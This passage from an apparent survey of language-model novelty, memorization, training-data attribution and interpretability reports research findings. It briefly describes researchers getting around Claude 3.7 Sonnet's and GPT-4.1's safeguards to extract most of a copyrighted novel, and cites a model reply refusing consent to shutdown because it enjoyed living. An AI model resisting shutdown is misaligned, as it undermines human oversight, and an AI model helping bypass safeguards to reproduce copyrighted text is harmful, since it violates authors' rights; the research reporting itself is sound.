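The third step is necessary because a raw similarity score is hard to interpret. Human text that is certainly not in the corpus still scores well above zero, since people write about the same subjects in similar ways, and a text's score also changes with its length. After calibration, a score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as comparable human writing is. A higher score means it is closer, and so less novel.

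In a paper accepted by a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. To test open-ended writing, they had the models continue the first 1,000 tokens of 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. The SmolLM continuations scored about 1, the same as the human-written originals, and the SmolLM2 continuations were slightly closer to the corpus. Both families stayed closer to their training text when they had no document to continue, especially in short outputs. A likely reason is that a prompt sets a particular subject that the model might rarely write about otherwise, whereas an unprompted model tends to produce whatever is common in its corpus.

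The researchers also scored the models' correct answers on three kinds of task. Solutions to school mathematics problems were relatively close to the corpus, which makes sense because there are few ways to write out a short calculation. Answers to general questions and rewritten texts were less similar to it. The SmolLM2 models with 360 million weights gave more novel answers than those with 1.7 billion, which matches the Pythia result for wording.

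Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, increased novelty on all three tasks for SmolLM2. In the older SmolLM family, the effect was clear only for general questions. But the researchers searched only the pre-training corpus, so some of the added novelty may be text the models learned elsewhere. In one example from Davydov and colleagues, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 was asked how many people are in its family and replied that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences. This reply scored as highly novel, with a similarity of 0.52, but it is a stock answer that developers teach during post-training.

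In another example, about swallowing chewing gum, the reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system. The untuned model wrote that swallowing gum is not harmful, an answer with a similarity of 4.88. The tuned model warned of a possible blockage, and its answer had a similarity of 0.51. The automatic check accepted both answers as correct, although they give nearly opposite advice. If it accepted many doubtful answers like this, some of the measured novelty is error.

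The method also depends on the networks that judge similarity, which have biases. The retrieval step, for example, ranks a piece of the corpus slightly higher when the relevant sentence comes near its beginning. With a different set of human answers as the baseline, tuned models remained more novel than untuned ones, but the two tuned SmolLM2 models swapped places in the ranking. In a blind test on 149 pairs of answers, a human reader's judgment of which answer was more novel matched the measure 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reader and one task. No comparable measurement exists for models close to the size of current commercial ones. Even with small models, this study took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

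### Novelty and quality

A string of random words is new by any of these measures, and a program can raise its novelty score by writing worse. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combine originality and quality in one score. If o is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data, and q is a quality rating between 0 and 1, the score is their harmonic mean:

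$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2\,o\,q}{o+q}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers. A perfect copy has o = 0 and scores zero however good it is, and gibberish scores close to zero because its q is close to zero. An output with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores only 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5.

The researchers gave open models 250 prompts for each of three tasks: completing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with the objects at hand. GPT-4o rated the quality of the responses, and its ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.53 to 0.62). The table gives average scores for runs of five tokens. The reference texts are the answers that came with each collection of prompts.

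| Task | Reference texts | OLMo 7B before post-training | OLMo 7B after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's story | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Line of poetry | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Practical problem | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

In the study by Padmakumar and colleagues, the post-trained model scored higher for novelty than the reference texts on two of the three tasks, so their summary that model text is less novel than human text holds only for the models without post-training. Some of the reference texts were also not written by people. The children's stories come from the TinyStories collection, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The poetry references scored low partly because only 36% of their five-token runs were new to the corpus, which would be expected if some of those lines were already on the web.

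The effect of post-training is more informative than the comparison with the references. Unlike Davydov and colleagues, Padmakumar and colleagues also searched the post-training data, so stock phrases from that stage counted as copies. The post-trained model's wording was still more original than the base model's on all three tasks, and its output was of higher quality, but they compared only one pair of models. Lu and colleagues had earlier reported that post-training lowers originality. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of internet text instead of the models' own training data.

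Changing the temperature or the prompt of a finished model helped less. Raising the temperature made OLMo 7B's wording steadily more original, but beyond a certain point the quality fell so much that the combined score dropped. Asking the post-trained model for novel answers made its stories and poems slightly more original and slightly worse, and lowered its combined score on the practical problems.

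Text is novel only in comparison with other text, which need not be the training corpus. *GENIE* (2026) compares a story with others written for the same prompt, taken from a collection of 3,404 stories that 21 models wrote for 50 prompts. A language model draws up questions about features such as plot, setting and characters, then answers them for each story. The score for each feature measures how much a story's answers differ from those of the others, so a story can score high for setting and low for plot. To check the scores, the researchers rewrote one feature of a story at a time, and the score for that feature changed. When they only paraphrased the story, no score changed significantly. A story unlike any training document may still be very similar to what other models write, which this kind of comparison can reveal but a search of the corpus would miss.

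None of these scores takes into account whether readers think the new wording is good. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of published fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages on the same subjects by two open OLMo models. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original, and an expression that met all three conditions counted as creative. The study collected 8,618 judgements, including those from a smaller test with newer models. They were then compared with how improbable each expression was, based on counts in the OLMo corpora.

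In about 91% of their judgements on the quarter of expressions that were most novel by corpus counts, writers did not call the expression creative. Creative expressions are rare at any level of n-gram novelty, though, since writers called only about 7% of all expressions original. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. The counts therefore provide some information about creativity, but far too little to replace a reader's judgement. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average by corpus counts. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very ordinary words and which a writer praised for showing the distance between two partners.

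For the two OLMo models, the more novel an expression was by corpus counts, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human passages showed no such pattern. The reason may be that some of a model's new wording comes from poor guesses, whereas an author generally has a reason for an unusual phrase. In the smaller test, the odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors. This is weak evidence, because the test used only five passages per model. The comparison was also with *New Yorker* fiction, a standard most human writing would not meet either, and both models now have successors.

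### Text that comes back word for word

At one extreme, a model reproduces a training passage exactly. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, distinguish between memorization and extraction. A trained model has memorized a training passage if its weights make the passage probable enough that the model can output it again. Extraction is getting the model to output the passage, which is how outsiders learn that it was memorized.

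Memorization is a matter of degree, because the probability that a model writes a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the preceding tokens. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model will write the whole passage in about 60% of attempts. If each has a probability of 0.9, it will do so in about 0.5% of attempts.

In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Luck can't plausibly explain a match in ordinary prose, because at the estimate of one bit per character used above, a 50-token continuation has about 2²⁴⁰, or 10⁷², plausible versions. But some text is much more predictable. A model can correctly continue a numbered list or a repeated refrain it has never seen, so Morris and colleagues compared their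 results on training passages with those on unseen ones.

Fifty tokens are only a few sentences. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book that appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches, so scattered matching phrases did not count. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

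| Model | Share of the book recovered | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | only after the researchers had got around its safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no need to get around safeguards |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no need to get around safeguards |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | only after the researchers had got around its safeguards; it refused to go on after the first chapter |

Each figure comes from a single run with the settings that had worked best for that model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorized. The choice of books matters even more, because the researchers mostly chose ones that Cooper and colleagues had already found to be heavily memorized in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, which could reproduce whole books almost exactly from a short opening. Even so, most attempts on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the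 text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, with at least 94% of two of them. Famous books probably appear many times in the training data, as complete copies and as quotations, which would fit the link between repetition and copying in the older models.

These results are compatible with the low rates of copying in ordinary output, because a model writing freely seldom produces the middle of a novel, whereas an extraction test deliberately prompts it to. A model far too small to store its whole corpus can also still have room for a great many complete books. At 3.6 bits per weight, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about 130,000 weights in a model with 70 billion.

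Refusals make the amount of memorized text hard to judge from outside. Developers train commercial models to decline requests for long copyrighted passages and often add filters, but neither step necessarily removes the text from the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models that refuse to recite long excerpts from books can still have memorized them word for word. The providers in the study by Ahmed and colleagues learned of the results in September 2025, but the researchers' method still worked on some of the systems when they tried it again 90 days later.

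Courts have begun to consider whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics that it had reproduced. The same year, the High Court in England decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. Courts in the United States have not yet ruled on the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to look at how a model behaves, so that a model would contain a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley previously represented AI companies in several such cases.

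## Which training documents lie behind an output that none of them contains

When a model reproduces a page of a novel, the source is easy to identify. Most output isn't copied from any one document, but the model still learned to write it from its training documents, and some of them must matter more than others. Researchers usually ask whether the model would have been less likely to write the output if it had been trained without a particular document.

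### What a text search finds

The quickest way to look for an output's sources is to search the training data for its wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds every run of tokens in an answer that also occurs in the data and is not part of a longer match. It keeps the longest and rarest runs, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one of the solution's calculation steps word for word in the post-training data.

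Liu and colleagues warn users not to conclude that a matching document caused the output. A phrase may occur in thousands of documents, so that removing any one of them would not change the output. A model may also learn a fact from a document whose wording it never repeats.

Small changes of wording can make a source hard to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. Each new name splits the match into short fragments that many programs share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than did a method that compares sets of small fingerprints.

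*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses OLMoTrace to search training text for matches to a 32-billion-weight OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's share would be small in any case because a decision takes only a few words, but the search still reveals almost nothing about the part of the answer that people would most like to trace.

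### Leaving out one sentence

The three-sentence corpus used earlier contained "the cat sat", "the cat slept" and "the dog sat". The rule that ignores the animal gave the unseen sentence "the dog slept" a probability of 1/9, or 0.11. With so little text, one can simply leave out a sentence and count again.

| Sentence left out | Probability of "the dog slept" after recounting | Estimate from an influence function |
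|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| the cat slept | 0 | 0.08 |
| the dog sat | 0 | 0.08 |

The new sentence depends entirely on two training sentences that do not contain it, because one has the only "slept" and the other has the only "dog". "The cat sat" makes the new sentence less likely, since it raises the probability of "cat" and "sat" instead.

For a large model, each row of such a table would take as much computation as the original training run. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. It calculates how the output would change if a document counted for very slightly more or less, then extends that slope to complete removal. In the table, the estimate is close for "the cat sat" and badly wrong for the other two, because the slope does not capture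 the effect of removing the last "slept". Removing one document among billions is usually a much smaller change, but the same error can occur when that document is the only source of a fact.

### The formula, term by term

Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss J over the corpus. At the minimum, the slope of J is zero in every direction. If a document z now counts for more by a small amount ε, the minimum moves to where ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, with L(z, θ) as the loss on that document. Differentiating this condition gives the direction in which the weights move, and multiplying by the effect of the weights on the output gives the influence:

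$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- **∇L(z, θ), the gradient of the training example.** This is a list with one number for each weight, which tells how fast the loss on the document would rise if that weight rose. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- **H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian.** The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place and one document can barely move them. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the movement in those directions and enlarges it in directions that hardly matter to the other documents.
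- **∇f(θ), the gradient of the query.** Here f is the log-probability of the output under study, given its prompt. Its gradient tells how fast that log-probability would rise with each weight.

Suppose a model has a single weight. If the training gradient is −0.5, the curvature is 4 and the query gradient is 2, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5), or 0.25. If the rest of the corpus constrained the weight ten times as strongly, the curvature would be 40 and the influence would be 0.025. A document therefore has a large influence when it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely and that the rest of the corpus constrains only weakly.

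### What a score means for a large model

A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The researchers also counted only influence that passes through the feed-forward weights, not the attention weights. Computing gradients for a whole training corpus takes about as much work as pre-training, so they searched a sample of documents and processed many queries together, which let them compute each document's gradient only once.

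A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes a single best set of weights and a training run that reached it. Large networks have many equally good sets of weights, and developers stop training early. Grosse and colleagues made the formula usable by replacing H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adding a small constant to keep the weights from moving too far. The score now estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the document slightly better, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or its weights. It no longer estimates what a model trained from scratch without the document would write.

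Grosse and colleagues made such adjustments to a model with 810 million weights and compared the results with their scores. The scores were about as accurate as those of an older method that takes far longer. The researchers did not test how well the adjustments reflect real training.

### Two early studies of larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four models from Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion weights. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each. One query was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down because it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages had little to do with the subject but shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's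 computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to dying of thirst. The largest model had apparently learned from passages with a similar theme, whatever their wording.

No passage had much influence by itself. On the study's scale, a score of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight outputs in this analysis. The researchers conclude that these outputs drew on a great many passages. Still, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of each output's positive influence.

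Surprisingly, a passage had a clear influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the output. For example, a text that mentions the first President and then George Washington would help a model complete "The first President of the United States was", but a text that mentions them in the reverse order would hardly help.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual answers with answers that require reasoning. Two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The team ranked 5 million pre-training documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer.

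For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, so the fall from 55% to 30% does not show that larger models depend less on documents that state the answer.

The mathematical answers seem to rest on documents that demonstrate a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This mostly did not hold for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

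Because Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the corpus, they may have missed rare documents that contained the mathematical answers. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents that ranked below the top 500. That argument is reasonable for sums with small numbers. They could not retrain on the pre-training corpus, and they tested the scores only partly, in a smaller experiment with post-training data. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen ones.

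### Grammar learned from sentences that do not contain it

With a small enough model, researchers can remove training text and measure the effect, which an influence function only estimates. Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 patterns of English grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026). Patil and colleagues had earlier removed every sentence containing a given pattern from a corpus, and models trained on the rest still learned much of the pattern. The models must have learned it from indirect evidence, which is text that helps a model learn a pattern without containing it, but the experiment did not identify that text.

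Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting weights. For each pattern, the researchers took pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a standard grammar test, in which only one sentence is grammatical. One pair consists of "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence x⁺ a higher probability than the ungrammatical x⁻.

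Accuracy is unsuitable for an influence function because it jumps from wrong to right and has no useful slope. The researchers instead used a smooth penalty based on the margin m between the two log-probabilities:

$$m=\log p_\theta(x^+)-\log p_\theta(x^-),\qquad \ell=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

A pair's weight in the gradient is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin by which the model scores the right sentence above the wrong one. The weight is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the margin is 3, so the pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right have the most weight.

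They ranked every training sentence by its influence on this penalty and used hand-written rules to discard sentences that contained the pattern. Of the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from the same starting weights with the remaining sentences in the same order. They tested the new model on pairs not used in the ranking. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

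Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the random removal did for all 15 patterns and in all five models. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across the patterns, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test. The effect was fairly specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, while removing another pattern's evidence lowered it by only 0.3.

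These sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did, with similarity scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high, but they were much closer in structure. Dai and colleagues broke down each rule into its grammatical conditions and counted how many a sentence met. For the 11 patterns that allowed this comparison, the influential sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. The table gives two examples.

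| Test pair | Influential sentence | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" / "itself" | "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." | A plural subject with "themselves", but no relative clause in between |
| "Raymond is selling this sketch" / "sketches" | "It is not positioned to compete with those products." | "This" or "those" with a matching noun |

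The "those products" example also shows a weakness, because most people would say the sentence does contain the pattern. For several patterns, including this one, the rules discarded a construction only when it used words from the test, so "indirect" there means the same grammar with other words. The rules may also have missed some sentences they should have discarded, and the researchers did not check a sample by hand.

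The size of the losses also needs careful interpretation, because they were generally largest for patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models got only 31% of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing, so the removal may have disturbed a shallow habit rather than a rule of grammar. But the original models scored 82% on a pattern with "only", and there the removal lowered the score by 42 points more than random removal did.

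For the five patterns with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers selected the indirect evidence for its influence but drew the 60,000 sentences at random and left many others with the pattern in place.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is the best evidence that influence scores can identify the sources of something a model was never shown. But it confirms only the combined effect of 60,000 sentences, not the score of any one sentence. It also took 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU hours, for models about one five-hundredth the size of the larger Command R model.

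### When retraining does not bear out the scores

Several studies have found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the reasons. The estimates can change with a network's depth and width, batch size and data order. Every training run also produces a somewhat different model, so a score from one model mixes a document's effect with random variation in that run. Averaging over many runs would separate the two, but nobody can afford to train a large model that many times.

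*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt by Coalson and colleagues to use influence scores to find the documents behind toxic output from a model with 160 million weights. Leaving out the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. The researchers then scored tokens in their immediate context and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of them. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, so adding up the scores by document had lost useful information.

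Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) reached a similar diagnosis by teaching invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. When one document taught each fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, EK-FAC ranked only 45% of them in the top 50. Another gradient method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. BM25 did well throughout, though the distinctive names in the invented facts made word matching easy.

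The usual loss makes it harder to find the training documents behind an output, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token that the model has learned well, with p = 0.99, contributes a hundredth of what it would without this factor, even if it is the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues used a loss without the 1 − p factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

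They also tested the correction on real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. The correction increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC and from 8% to 40% with TRAK. This is encouraging, but the facts in their own benchmark were taught in post-training and had one-token answers, which gave attribution an obvious target that a paragraph of new prose lacks.

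*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) made the search harder for methods that rely on resemblance. The researchers further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and added decoys that kept an article's subject and style but not the facts needed for an answer. The best of eleven text-search methods placed a true source among its first ten results 37% of the time. A ranking network that the researchers trained on answers with known sources did so 52% of the time. However, the network finds documents that support an answer, and these may not have caused it.

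### Outputs with too many sources

Even perfectly accurate scores for individual documents can explain an output poorly. If 50 articles state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, although removing all 50 would remove the fact. Matlin and colleagues point out that adding up the individual scores does not give the effect of removing the group. If an output depends slightly on each of millions of documents, a list of the ten largest contributors leaves out most of the contribution.

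Matlin and colleagues propose using the scores to find out what influential documents have in common, then testing that property on new data. The grammar experiment did part of this, since the structure shared by the removed sentences is more informative than any one of them. The documents that show how to calculate a slope are a similar case. This kind of explanation can describe the text a model needed in training, but it can't identify which author deserves credit for a particular sentence.

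Another approach is to build models whose sources are easier to trace. In PRISM, the design that Ley and colleagues propose, an otherwise ordinary transformer makes each prediction from a small number of learned vectors called prototypes. Training keeps each prototype close to a group of similar contexts from the corpus. If the active prototypes pᵢ have strengths aᵢ, and r is whatever they fail to capture, the scores for the next token are

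$$\text{scores}=W r+\sum_i a_i\,W p_i$$

where W is the table that turns a vector into a score for every token. One can read off how much each prototype contributed, look up the contexts near it, or switch it off. The researchers built such models with up to 1.6 billion weights, and their average accuracy was no more than 2.5 points below that of ordinary models. Tracing a prediction to training text was about 500 times faster than with standard gradient methods. But only the last step is open to inspection. The layers that turn the context into a vector, and so decide which prototypes respond, are as opaque as in any other transformer.

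### Closed corpora

All of these methods need the training data, and most developers of commercial models do not publish theirs. The two studies of larger models relied on access to private corpora at Anthropic and Cohere. Ruis and colleagues released their questions and some of the documents they found, but outsiders cannot repeat the search. Outsiders can study open model families such as OLMo. However, Liu and colleagues think influence functions require too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so they built a text search instead.

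A developer could offer such a search without publishing its corpus, because only the company running OLMoTrace needs to have the data. The results would still show users passages from the corpus, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these passages can include copyrighted text and personal information.

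## Why the computation cannot be read off the weights

Publishing a model's weights, as Olmo 3's developers did, does not explain the computation inside it. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each step for a purpose and usually gives it a name that records that purpose. With a language model, people write the training procedure, which sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, writing on the research site Neuronpedia, compare models with living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without anyone programming them.

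The number of weights is part of the difficulty. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of them to predict one token, and reading them at one per second would take about 1,550 years. The reader would learn very little, because a weight is only a number that multiplies some activity in the network, and its effect depends on the rest of the network and on the text.

A neuron in a layer's feed-forward step produces one number, its activity, for each token. Some neurons have an obvious role, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear role seem to be rare in large language models. Many others respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues that found neurons for French text in the Pythia models. Switching one off raised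 the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the larger model hardly depended on that neuron.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the layer's activity that stands for something a person can recognise. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, but they can store a third feature if the directions overlap.

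Suppose that features for French, program code and dogs lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Their directions are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the layer's activity is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. A later layer can read the strength of the French feature by multiplying h with the French direction. Since the product of any two different directions is cos 120°, or −0.5, the result is

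$$h\cdot w_1=f_1-0.5\,f_2-0.5\,f_3$$

Each reading therefore includes −0.5 times the activity of the other two features. Networks commonly apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In this example, ReLU removes the interference whenever only one feature is present.

| Features present at strength 1 | Readings for French, code, dogs | Readings after ReLU |
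|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the reading for each is half what it should be. When all three are present, the activity is the same as when none are, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart.

These errors matter little if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each occurs in 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then only 1% of the tokens with any feature have more than one. If each occurs in half of all tokens, the figure is 57%. The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The first neuron's activity is 1 for French and −0.5 for both code and dogs, so it has no single meaning.

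Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were common. When the features were rare, it stored more than two by using overlapping directions. Networks without ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks.

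Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so overlaps can be much smaller than 0.5. There is good but indirect evidence that language models use this. A neuron that responds to two features doesn't prove superposition, because the features may be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, in which case both neurons respond to both features. Gurnee and colleagues found better evidence in neurons that respond to a compound word. These neurons also responded to unrelated word combinations, but the sum of three neurons' activations identified the compound almost perfectly. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment did not show that the layer held more features than neurons.

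### Sparse autoencoders

In the example, the three directions are known in advance. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that takes in the activity h of one layer and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$z=\sigma(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c$$

The list z has one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The columns of D are the directions, and ĥ is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts the tables U and D and the offsets b and c to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping few entries active at once. Researchers then look at the passages in which an entry is most active and give the entry a label, such as "French text".

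The output is a short list of labelled features for each token, plus the part of h that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Many dictionary entries never become active. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were in use. Neither number is a count of the model's features, because researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance and several entries may represent the same feature.

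An autoencoder may also unhelpfully split one general feature into many narrow ones. In a related problem called absorption, a narrow entry replaces a general one in some contexts, so an entry for words beginning with a certain letter may miss some of those words. A newer design trains each nested part of the dictionary to rebuild the activity on its own. In a test on Google's Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but was slightly less accurate.

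Another difficulty is that training an autoencoder to rebuild a model's activity rewards it for capturing large directions, whether or not they affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe a standard autoencoder that used 593 entries for a cluster around one such direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An autoencoder also trained to preserve the model's predictions used two entries for the cluster.

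Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that an autoencoder whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found directions the network uses. To establish that the network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activity along it and measure the effect on the output.

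### Transcoders and the replacement model

Even a perfect autoencoder describes activity at only one point in the network, without explaining how the next step turns it into something new. A transcoder imitates that step. It takes in the input of a feed-forward step and predicts the step's output, again using only a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x is the input at layer ℓ, a the feature activity and ŷ the predicted output, then

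$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{dec}^{k\to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The table W_enc determines which activity turns a feature on, and W_dec determines what the feature adds to each later layer.

The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%.

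Replacing all the feed-forward steps with the transcoder produces a replacement model that can run on its own. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder by excluding easy tokens. Errors also accumulate, because each layer receives input that the previous layers have distorted.

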